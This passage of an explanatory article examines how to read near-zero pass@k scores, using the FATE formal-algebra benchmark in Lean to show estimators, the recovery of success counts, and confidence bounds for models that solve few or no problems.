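# Pass@k near zero: what a pass@64 of 0 or 3 percent shows about a model's ability

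## What pass@k measures and how FATE used it

Pass@k measures how often a language model solves a problem when given k tries. The model produces k solutions, a person or a program marks them, and the problem counts as solved if at least one is correct. So pass@1 is how often a single try succeeds, and pass@64 is how often at least one of 64 tries does. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the measure in 2021 for models that write code, and researchers in formal mathematics, where software checks each step of a proof, have since adopted it.

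In 2025 a group of mathematicians tested eight models on FATE, a set of algebra problems with machine-checked proofs. The best pass@64 was 3 percent on the middle of its three parts, and all eight models scored 0 percent on the hardest. Unlike most benchmark scores, scores this low rest on few or no successes. The models may have lacked the ability to solve these problems, but the scores alone don't settle that, because of what pass@64 averages.

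### Attempts, success rates and the formula

A language model writes its output piece by piece, picking each piece at random from a list of weighted options, so the same question can get different answers. An *attempt* is one sampled solution to one problem, which the *checker* marks correct or incorrect. The *protocol* is everything besides the model that stays the same throughout the test: the prompt, tools, length limit, sampling settings and checker. For a given model, protocol and problem, the *success rate*, p, is the probability that an attempt is correct.

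We can't observe p directly. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) treat it as a fixed and generally unknown number, so running more attempts produces more random outcomes without changing p. Its value depends on the model and the prompt as well as the problem.

The formula follows in two steps. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Average that over the N problems of the benchmark, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, do, and the result is

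pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k],

where pᵢ is the success rate on problem i. Evaluators, who don't know the pᵢ, estimate this average from counts of correct attempts.

Pass@k is calculated for each problem and then averaged, and the order matters. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, one that the model never solves (p = 0) and one with p = 10%. The mean success rate is 5%, and putting 5% into the formula gives a pass@64 of 96%. The real pass@64 is 50%, because the model is almost certain to solve the second problem within 64 attempts and will never solve the first. Working backward from pass@64 to success rates is also unreliable, because very different models can have the same score. A pass@64 of 3% on 100 problems fits a model that always solves three of them and never solves the other 97, but it fits equally well a model with a success rate of about 0.05% on every problem.

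"Independent" means that each attempt is a fresh draw from the same prompt, made without seeing earlier attempts. If a model reads the error messages from its twelfth attempt before it writes the thirteenth, the success rate changes and the formula no longer applies. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a cruder mistake, in which evaluators count a single program's test cases as separate attempts. Independence doesn't require variety. A model that makes the same error on a problem nearly every time can still be making independent attempts, with a very low p on that problem.

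Here is how pass@64 behaves for a single problem at four success rates:

| Success rate p | 64 × p | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.64% | 0.64% |
| 0.1% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 64% | 47% |
| 5% | 320% | 96% |

In the top two rows, pass@64 is very nearly 64p, the expected number of correct attempts in a batch of 64 (0.064 when p is 0.1%). When that number is small, a batch almost never contains more than one success, so the expected number of successes and the chance of at least one are nearly equal. The expansion is 1 − (1 − p)^64 = 64p − 2016p² + …, and at p = 0.1% the squared term subtracts only 0.2 percentage points. At p = 1%, 64p is already far too high an estimate, and at 5% it exceeds 1, so it can't be a probability.

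For a problem the model hardly ever solves, pass@64 is about 64 times the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. As that chance rises from one in a thousand to one in twenty, pass@64 rises from 6% to 96%.

### When many attempts are worth having

One can object that a large k makes any model look good. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, a January 2026 post by Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, illustrates this with dice. Suppose a six-sided die "passes" when it lands on six. The chance of at least one pass is 42% in three throws (Brooker gives 45%, a small error) and 84% in ten. A twenty-sided die that passes on only 5% of throws has a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%, which would be an excellent benchmark result. Brooker points out that people who use an AI agent don't forgive nine failures for one success, and prefers pass^k for them, the probability that all k attempts succeed.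 For the twenty-sided die and k = 3, that is about one in 8,000.

This is fair when a human has to read the attempts, but much less so when a machine does. Brooker allows an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop. If a program can test 64 candidate solutions and keep the one that works, the other 63 use only some computing time. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gives the classic demonstration on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250, while the best single-sample system at the time resolved 43%. Where no automatic check existed, the usual ways of picking an answer (a majority vote, or a second model that scores the candidates) stopped improving after several hundred samples.

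A model's samples can include a correct answer far more often than a system can pick it out. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) raised the number of samples per problem from 8 to 16 on a hard set of geometry problems. The share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the answer picked by a trained selection method rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists the few domains that have a dependable checker: code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant, and numerical answers with a key. In all other domains, it argues, a score that counts any correct sample measures "what the model could reach given a verifier it will not have."

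Test suites are also finite, so a wrong program can pass one. Each further attempt adds another chance of such a *false acceptance*. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that the resulting loss in real successes is at most the number of attempts times the average rate of false acceptance. A small batch therefore gives almost the result a perfect checker would, but a large one may not. The concern for scores near zero is a bit different, because three false acceptances could account for an entire result of three solved problems.

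### Lean

Formal proof offers about the most reliable checking available. Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A user writes a mathematical statement and then a proof, and a core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, now has nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura 2026) reports that one kernel checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. De Moura wrote that post after AI agents found bugs in the official kernel in 2026, and Lean now includes additional kernels for double-checking. A typical benchmark problem is a Lean file containing a theorem followed by "sorry", Lean's placeholder for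 a missing proof, which the model has to replace with an actual proof.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended, a limit that the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, gives a good example. It states what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, for all natural numbers a, b, c and every exponent from 3 up. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The file with the false statement compiles, but no proof of the statement ever will. If a benchmark problem contained such a mistake, every attempt by every model on that problem would be recorded as a failure.

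### How FATE works

FATE stands for Formal Algebra Theorem Evaluation. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *FATE*, wanted something closer to research mathematics than the contest problems on which provers were by then scoring near 100%. Jiang and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The series has three parts:

- FATE-M, 150 textbook exercises
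- FATE-H, 100 problems at the level of honors exams or graduate courses
- FATE-X, 100 problems at the level of PhD qualifying exams or above

Problems about simple groups illustrate how the difficulty rises from FATE-M to FATE-H to FATE-X. A group is simple if its only normal subgroups are the trivial one and itself, and a standard exercise is to show that no group of a given size is simple. Sylow's theorem restricts how many subgroups of certain sizes a group can have. In the FATE-M version of the exercise, applying the theorem once is enough. In the FATE-H version, a solver has to apply it to every prime factor of the group's size, then show that the subgroups would contain more elements than the group has. In a FATE-X problem about groups of size 1785, those steps leave several cases open, and the solver must also examine how the subgroups for one prime relate to those for another.

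Nearly twenty postdocs and PhDs in algebra collected 400 candidate problems, five Lean specialists formalized 200 of them, and two reviewers spent more than 20 hours each on corrections. In FATE-X, 38% of the problems use concepts that Mathlib didn't yet define, so the problem file contains the definitions and the solver has to prove the basic facts about them from scratch. To test difficulty, Jiang and colleagues also gave PhD students and postdocs in algebra five problems each and two and a half hours to solve them. They got 73% right on FATE-H and 21% on FATE-X. They wrote ordinary proofs in words, so their results show how hard the algebra is, not how hard the models' task was.

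That task was whole-proof generation. The model received the Lean statement and wrote a complete proof in one go. It could use at most 64k tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and received no error messages from Lean. Each model made 64 independent attempts at each problem. A script threw out any file that changed the theorem or its definitions, or that contained suspicious keywords such as "axiom". Lean checked the rest, with a limit of 300 seconds per file. A file passed if it compiled and contained no "sorry".

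Five of the eight models were general reasoning models and three were specialized theorem provers. Their pass@64 scores were:

| Model | Type | FATE-M | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | general | 51.3% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | general | 45.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | general | 16.0% | 0% | 0% |
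| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | prover | 62.7% | 3% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | prover | 48.7% | 2% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | prover | 36.0% | 2% | 0% |

FATE-H and FATE-X, the two harder parts, have 100 problems each, so one percentage point is one problem. The best models solved three FATE-H problems at least once. Each of the eight models made 6,400 attempts on FATE-X, 51,200 in total, and none of the attempts passed.

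Brooker complained that pass@k makes models look better than they are, but the same leniency makes a score of zero meaningful evidence. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving each FATE-X problem on each attempt would on average have solved about six of them under this protocol, and a model with a 1% chance would have solved about 47. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), which comes from work on a newer proving system, cites the 3% and the 0% and describes FATE-H and FATE-X as "well beyond" the reach of popular open-source provers.

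### What the numbers leave open

A result of three successes, or none, depends partly on luck. A second run of 64 attempts at each problem might have given o3 two solved problems or five. Milletarì and Kundu also distinguish a model's performance on a fixed benchmark, here these 100 problems, from its performance on the wider population of problems they represent. More attempts can make the estimate of the first as precise as anyone likes, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from leaving other problems untested.

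A failed attempt may not reflect the model's ability. A misstated theorem would produce 64 rejections no matter how good the prover was. A script that discards files over a harmless change might do the same, as might a time limit that cuts off a slow but valid proof. Successes need the same scrutiny when there are only two or three of them.

The hardest question is what the scores show about ability. Wang and colleagues hold that a model lacks a capability if it finds no solution "despite exhaustive sampling". Whether 64 attempts are exhaustive is debatable, and one of FATE's own results makes it harder to read its zeros that way. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on both of the harder parts, FATE-H and FATE-X. But it normally worked out a proof in words before writing any Lean, and Jiang and colleagues report that when expert algebraists graded one such proof per problem, 71% were correct on FATE-H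 and 33% on FATE-X. So for many of these problems, the model had a correct argument in words but could not turn it into Lean that compiled.

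## Recovering the success counts behind a reported percentage

A pass@64 of 3% on FATE-H could mean anywhere from 3 to 192 correct proofs in 6,400 attempts. Jiang and colleagues also published pass@k for smaller k, calculated from the same attempts. When a model has solved only two or three problems, those figures nearly determine how many correct proofs it found for each.

### Averaging over every set of k attempts

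The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to draw k attempts per problem and count the problems with at least one correct attempt. Kulal and colleagues did this for computer programs in 2019. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warned that the result "can have high variance". They drew more attempts than k, counted the correct ones, and used a formula that has since become standard. If c of the n attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate of pass@k for that problem is

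1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its problems. Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem and reported values of k up to 100.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives the formula by considering every possible set of k attempts among the n. Each set scores 1 if it contains a correct attempt and 0 if it doesn't. Because the attempts are independent, each set's expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the quantity to estimate. The average score over all C(n, k) sets has the same expected value, even though the sets overlap heavily, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent.

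A set scores 0 only if all k of its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such sets. Dividing that number by C(n, k) gives the share of sets that score 0, and subtracting this share from 1 gives the formula. For example, if one of four attempts is correct and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct attempt, so the estimate is 1/2.

For calculation by hand, another form of the same ratio is easier:

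C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (n − k)/n × (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) × …, with c factors in all.

The pass@k estimate is 1 minus the chance that all c correct attempts fall outside a randomly chosen set of k. With 64 attempts, two of them correct, and k = 32, that chance is 32/64 × 31/63, or about 0.246, so the estimate is about 0.754.

### Why the shortcut comes out too low

A simpler estimate of pass@k avoids the combinatorics by using c/n as the success rate, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment differs from the true value.

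In the four-attempt example, the shortcut gives 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16, instead of 1/2, because it allows the same attempt to be drawn twice. That happens in four of the 16 possible draws, and a repeated attempt adds no new chance of success. More generally, 1 − (1 − x)^k flattens as x rises, so a c/n below p lowers the estimate more than a c/n equally far above p raises it. Milletarì and Kundu make the corresponding argument for pass^k, where all k attempts must succeed and the shortcut comes out too high instead of too low.

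The bias is large when successes are rare and n is no bigger than k. For a problem with a success rate of 0.1%, the true pass@64 is 6.2%, but the shortcut applied to 64 attempts gives 4.0% on average. For a fixed k, the bias shrinks as n grows.

If n is smaller than k, no unbiased formula for pass@k exists. Suppose an evaluator makes a single attempt and wants pass@2, which is 2p − p². Any estimate must assign one number to a failure and another to a success, so its expected value is a straight line in p, which can't match the curve 2p − p² at every p. More generally, the expected value of an estimate from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k has degree k. Walder and Karkhanis take this result from a 1950 theorem of Kolmogorov's. So FATE's 64 attempts can't give an unbiased pass@128, and estimating it requires added assumptions about how success rates vary.

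### What happens when n equals k

FATE drew 64 attempts per problem, so for pass@64 there is only one set to average over, the full 64. The estimate for a problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded, whether one or sixty, and 0 if none did. This is the same result as the direct count, which the formula was meant to improve on.

A score of 0 is equally coarse. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% yields no correct attempt in 94% of 64-attempt runs. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the unbiased estimator and then interprets a low pass@k as "a fundamental barrier in exploring valid reasoning trajectories". The estimate alone can't support that interpretation, because at n = k a problem the model would solve once in a thousand attempts usually gets the same 0 as one it could never solve.

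Evaluators still use this design on much easier tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass@1 of 51.70%. A task that the model completed once counts the same toward pass@20 as one it completed every time.

Drawing more attempts than k softens the all-or-nothing scoring. For pass@64, this is the credit that a problem earns:

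| Correct attempts | n = 64 | n = 128 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 44% |
| 4 | 100% | 94% | 69% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.7% | 90% |

The effect on precision follows from the estimator's variance, for which Milletarì and Kundu give an exact expression. Write q for the chance of failure, 1 − p. For one problem,

variance = Σ P(r) × q^(2k − r) − q^(2k), summed over r from 0 to k.

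Here P(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k attempts share exactly r attempts, which is C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k). Two such sets contain 2k − r different attempts, and both sets fail only if all of those attempts fail. At n = k the two sets are always identical, so the variance is q^k − q^(2k), which equals pass@k × (1 − pass@k), the variance of a single biased coin flip.

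When successes are very rare, the variance is close to k²p/n, so doubling n roughly halves it. On a benchmark of 100 problems, each with a success rate of 0.1%, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is 2.4 percentage points with 64 attempts per problem, 1.7 with 128 and 1.2 with 256. Nearly all of this gain comes from having more data. Running the 64-attempt test twice and averaging the two scores would do almost as well as the formula does with 128 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the formula helps more, and going from 64 to 128 attempts cuts the variance by 58% instead of half.

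These calculations require p, which evaluators don't know. If they substitute c/n, a problem with no successes gets an estimated standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't show that the true success rate is zero, and evaluators need an upper bound on that rate to express the uncertainty.

### o3's seven proofs

Jiang and colleagues report these FATE-H scores, in percent, for the four models that proved anything:

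| k | o3 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | Kimina-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

These figures come from the unbiased estimator, and with 100 problems a score in percent is simply the sum of the estimates for the individual problems. Unsolved problems add nothing. A solved problem adds an amount that depends only on its number of correct attempts:

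| Correct attempts | Adds at k = 16 | Adds at k = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 0.754 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.943 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.974 |
| 6 | 0.836 | 0.988 |

A published score of 2.2% can stand for anything from 2.15% to 2.25%, because the scores are rounded rather than truncated. For example, 52 solved problems out of FATE-M's 150 make 34.67%, and the published figure is 34.7%. For o3, the elimination goes as follows.

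1. At k = 64 each solved problem adds exactly 1, so a score of 3.0 means three solved problems.
2. At k = 1 a problem adds c/64. A score of 0.1 stands for a sum between 0.05 and 0.15, which puts the total number of correct attempts between 4 and 9. There are 22 ways to split such a total among three problems.
3. At k = 32 the sum must lie between 2.15 and 2.25. If two problems had one correct attempt each, the sum would stay below 2.0. If every problem had at least two, it would be at least 2.26. So exactly one problem has a single correct attempt, and the other two must add between 1.65 and 1.75. Two and three correct attempts add 1.635, which is too little, and three and three add 1.762, which is too much. Only 1-2-4, 1-2-5 and 1-2-6 remain.
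4. At k = 16 those splits give 1.38, 1.47 and 1.53. The published figure is 1.4, so only 1-2-4 fits.

The split 1-2-4 gives 0.11, 0.22, 0.42, 0.78, 1.38, 2.20 and 3.00, matching the whole published column. o3 therefore found seven correct proofs in 6,400 attempts, a success rate of about 0.11%. It solved one of the three problems in only one attempt, without which its pass@64 would have been 2%. For the same counts, the shortcut formula would have given 2.5% instead of 3%.

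### Equal scores from unequal counts

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has the same pass@64 as o3, but its pass@1 of 0.4% corresponds to between 23 and 28 correct proofs. Its score of 2.5 at k = 32 allows two kinds of split. Either one problem has a single proof, adding 0.5, and two others have enough proofs to add almost 1 each, or two problems have two proofs each, adding 0.754 apiece, and a third has all the rest. The score of 2.2 at k = 16 rules out the second kind, which would reach 1.9 at most. The other scores in the column, especially the 1.1 at k = 4, narrow the possible proof counts for the three problems to 1-8-14, 1-9-13, 1-10-12 and 1-11-11, each of which totals 23.

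Two models with a pass@64 of 3% thus differ by a factor of more than three in how often a single attempt succeeds. If DeepSeek-Prover-V2's successes are split 1-11-11, it proves two of its problems about once in six attempts, so a user who makes 20 attempts could expect to get proofs of both. On the problem it proved most often, o3 averaged 16 attempts per proof.

The same elimination works for the remaining two models, though it leaves more than one total for each:

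| Model | Problems solved | Correct attempts out of 6,400 | Correct attempts per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 | 7 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 3 | 23 | 1 on one problem, 22 on the other two |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2 | 24 to 28 | 5 or 6 on one, 18 to 23 on the other |
| Kimina-Prover | 2 | 30 to 35 | 3 on one, 27 to 32 on the other |

Kimina-Prover found the most proofs but ties for last place at k = 64, because almost all of its proofs are of one problem, which it proved in 27 to 32 of its 64 attempts. o3 ties for first place with the fewest proofs. It scores below all three specialized provers up to k = 16 and passes Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover only at k = 32. Which of o3 and Kimina-Prover scores higher on FATE-H therefore depends on the number of attempts, and the published pass@64 scores, 3% for o3 and 2% for Kimina-Prover, compare them only at 64 attempts.

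Small values of k also matter when comparing models by compute. Jiang and colleagues compared the open models at a roughly equal computing budget, calculated as model size times output length times number of attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.7% with two attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 billion, scored 2.0% with 30 attempts and used slightly less compute in total. With 64 attempts each, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored higher.

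The reconstruction works only when a model has solved very few problems. On FATE-M, o3 solved 77 of 150, and seven rounded percentages aren't enough to determine a separate success count for each of the 77. The total is still easy to calculate, since a pass@1 of 24.8% over 9,600 attempts means about 2,380 correct proofs. Pass@64 hides differences between models on FATE-M too. Goedel-Prover-V2 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by only 48.7% to 45.3% at k = 64, but by 21.2% to 11.6% at k = 1.

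A pass@1 calculated this way isn't necessarily the best a model can do with one attempt. Jiang and colleagues left the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, at each model's default. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts help only when there are many of them.

Milletarì and Kundu found the same kind of hidden difference on Li and colleagues' business tasks, where scores were far from zero. They compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. The training raised pass@1 in all five business areas, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. At k = 5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 the two versions scored almost the same.

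## What zero or three successes allow you to conclude

A model that fails a problem 64 times in a row may still have a true success rate well above zero. Evaluators can calculate an *upper bound*, the largest success rate consistent with the results at a chosen confidence level. For zero successes, the upper bound has a simple formula.

### The bound for zero successes

As in the pass@k formula, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, so an unbroken run of failures is evidence against large values of p. The usual convention is to reject every value of p that gives the observed run less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the bound is

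1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 64 failures this is 4.6%, or about one success in 22 attempts.

A popular shortcut, the rule of three, replaces the formula with 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the equation becomes np = 3. For 64 attempts, the shortcut gives 4.7%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalized it in 1983. Doctors use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. If 300 patients took a drug and none had a complication, the true complication rate could still be 1%.

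The 95% means that evaluators who always calculate the bound this way will set it below the true success rate at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular p has a 95% chance of being under 4.6%, because calculating that chance requires assuming how likely different success rates were before the test.

The same formula, (1 − p)^n, shows what a test of a given length can detect:

| Success rate p | Chance of no success in 64 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success | Probability of p after 64 failures |
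|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 29,956 | 49.8% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 | 48% |
| 1% | 53% | 299 | 34% |
| 5% | 4% | 59 | 4% |

The last column assumes someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that the model can never solve the problem and that it solves it at rate p. After 64 failures, this person should consider a 5% success rate very unlikely, but their belief in a 0.1% rate should hardly change.

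Kaur applies this reasoning to safety tests, where the rare event is a harmful output. Suppose a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts. That result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps to tell the two rates apart. But it is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Kaur uses such calculations against critics who dismiss clean results altogether. Developers can calculate before a test how much a clean result would be worth, which depends on the harm rate they want to exclude.

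Some training methods draw a conclusion from far fewer attempts. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 answers to a question. If none is correct, it labels the question as beyond the model's knowledge and rewards the model for answering "I don't know". The upper bound for 0 of 16 is 17%, and a question with a 5% success rate would get this label 44% of the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the label is an estimate that depends on the number of samples and doesn't establish that the knowledge is absent.

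### From one problem to the whole benchmark

The 4.6% bound applies to a problem that the evaluator picked before seeing the results. More often, people look at the results first and then ask about the problems the model failed. o3 left 97 FATE-H problems unsolved, and bad luck could explain a few of those. If 100 problems all had success rates just above 4.6%, nearly five would go unsolved through bad luck, and the bound would be too low for each of those.

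Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, for categories such as genetic mutations that haven't yet turned up in any patient. An upper bound that covers all the unseen categories at once is ln(M/0.05)/n, where M is the total number of categories and n is the number of samples. With 100 problems and 64 attempts each, the bound is 11.9%, so we can be 95% confident that none of o3's 97 unsolved problems has a success rate above 12%. Colombi and colleagues warn against using 97 instead of 100 in the formula, because the number of unsolved problems depends partly on luck.

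Evaluators can bound the average success rate over a benchmark much more tightly. On FATE-X, each model failed all 6,400 of its attempts, and the formula with n = 6,400 gives an upper bound of 0.047%, or about one success in 2,100 attempts. But the formula assumes a single success rate, and the problems surely differ in difficulty, so we need to check whether the bound still holds.

If 6,400 failures in a row rule out an average success rate when all 100 problems have the same rate, they also rule it out when the rates differ. The chance of 6,400 failures is the product of (1 − pᵢ)^64 over the 100 problems, where pᵢ is the success rate on problem i. When non-negative numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are all equal. So for a given average success rate, failing every attempt is most likely when every problem has the same rate. For example, suppose two problems have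 an average success rate of 50% and the model attempts each once. If both have a rate of 50%, the chance of two failures is 25%. If one has a rate of 100% and the other 0%, the chance is zero. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) gives the inequality and the bound.

*Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) shows that the standard lower bound, which assumes equal success rates, is slightly too high when the rates differ and there is exactly one success. The bound on the average rate should then be 0.05/n instead of about 0.0513/n. The error is tiny, since Mattner and Tasto calculate that the real confidence level never falls below 94.87%. They also prove that the usual two-sided 95% interval remains valid for unequal rates. For o3's seven proofs in 6,400 attempts on FATE-H, this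 interval runs from 0.04% to 0.23%.

On FATE-X, the bound on the average success rate also limits the rate on each problem. If the average over 100 problems is at most 0.047%, the rates add up to at most 4.7%, so no problem can have a rate above 4.7%. Colombi and colleagues' larger bound is unnecessary when the model has failed every attempt.

Drawing a conclusion about graduate algebra in general requires a different calculation, because the 100 problems are a sample from a wider population. Each problem provides one observation, solved or unsolved, and the chance that a randomly drawn problem is solved is the population's pass@64. If none of the 100 problems is solved, the 95% upper confidence bound on that pass@64 is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 3.0%.

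If a model scored 0% on FATE-X, the same upper limit of about 3% applies to its expected score in a second run on the same 100 problems, again because unequal difficulty only makes a score of zero less likely. With some luck, it might solve four problems, but five would be surprising if the model and protocol hadn't changed. A problem solved in only one of two identical runs is equally likely to be solved in either, so the chance that all five are solved in the second run is 1 in 32.

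The 0.047% bound does not apply to the wider population of problems. Suppose the model could solve 2% of all such problems every time and the other 98% never. Its average success rate would be 2%, more than 40 times the bound. A random set of 100 problems would still have a 13% chance of containing none that it could solve, so the FATE-X result would not be surprising. With such a set, any further attempts at the same 100 problems would also fail.

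Even the 3% figure assumes that the problems are independent draws from the population. Milletarì and Kundu call this a modeling assumption that deliberately selected or related tasks may violate. Algebraists chose FATE's problems by hand, and at least two FATE-X problems are nearly the same. One is to prove that no group of size 396 is simple, and the other is to prove this for size 1785. A model that could prove one would have a better chance of proving the other. The 100 problems therefore provide somewhat less information than 100 unrelated ones would, so the true bound is somewhat above 3%.

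### Intervals for three solved problems

When a model has solved a few problems, we can also calculate a lower limit. The standard exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the same logic as the bound for zero, with a 2.5% chance of error on each side. For three solved problems out of 100, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. A model with a true pass@64 of 0.6% would solve three or more problems only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true pass@64 of 8.5% would solve three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. So o3's score of 3% on FATE-H is consistent with an ability to solve anywhere from one such problem in 160 to one in 12 within 64 attempts.

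Most published error bars come from a simpler method, the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. For a proportion x from N problems, the standard error is √(x(1 − x)/N). This is zero when x = 0, so the interval for 0 successes on 100 problems runs from 0% to 0%.

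The bootstrap, which many people use when they distrust the bell curve, fails in the same way. It creates thousands of artificial data sets by drawing from the observed results with replacement, then measures how much the score varies among them. If every observed result is a failure, every artificial data set contains only failures, so the measured variation is zero.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports zero-width intervals of this kind on real benchmarks, including a set of 20 tool-use questions and a 15-question mathematics contest. On simulated 100-question benchmarks with known success rates, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

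That figure averages over success rates from 0% to 100%, and the method does much worse near zero. If the true pass@64 is 3% and the benchmark has 100 problems, the 95% interval contains 3% only 80% of the time, mainly because the interval is too short to reach 3% when the model solves one problem or none.

Here is what five methods give for the two FATE results:

| Method | 0 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
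|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.3% to 6.3% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 3.6% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 1.1% to 8.4% |

The exact upper limit for 0 of 100 is 3.6% here instead of 3.0% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at the top instead of 5%. In the right-hand column, the normal approximation extends below zero, as it does for any score of one, two or three out of 100. The bootstrap interval starts at 0%, although a model that solved three problems has a pass@64 above zero.

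Wilson's 1927 method also uses a bell curve, but it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate value of the true rate. If the true rate were 2%, scores would vary even though this one was zero, so the interval doesn't shrink to a single point. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. But for a claim that a model can't do something, an interval that is slightly too wide is safer than one that is slightly too narrow.

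### Comparing o3 with Claude Sonnet 4

On FATE-H, o3 solved three of 100 problems and Claude Sonnet 4 solved none, which is very weak evidence that o3 is better. Both models attempted the same problems, so we can compare them problem by problem. The 97 that neither solved don't favor either model, and the other three favor o3. If the models were equally good at problems of this kind, each of those three would have been as likely to favor Claude Sonnet 4, and the chance of all three favoring the same model would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25.

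This test can give a p-value below 0.05 only if one model solved at least six problems that the other didn't. No model solved more than three problems on FATE-H, so none of the 28 pairwise comparisons among the eight models could have produced a significant difference in pass@64, whatever the models' real abilities.

The separate attempts contain more information. o3 proved its three problems in one, two and four of its 64 attempts. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 had the same success rate as o3 on every problem. Then the four correct proofs of one problem could have turned up anywhere among the two models' 128 attempts, and the chance that all four were o3's is

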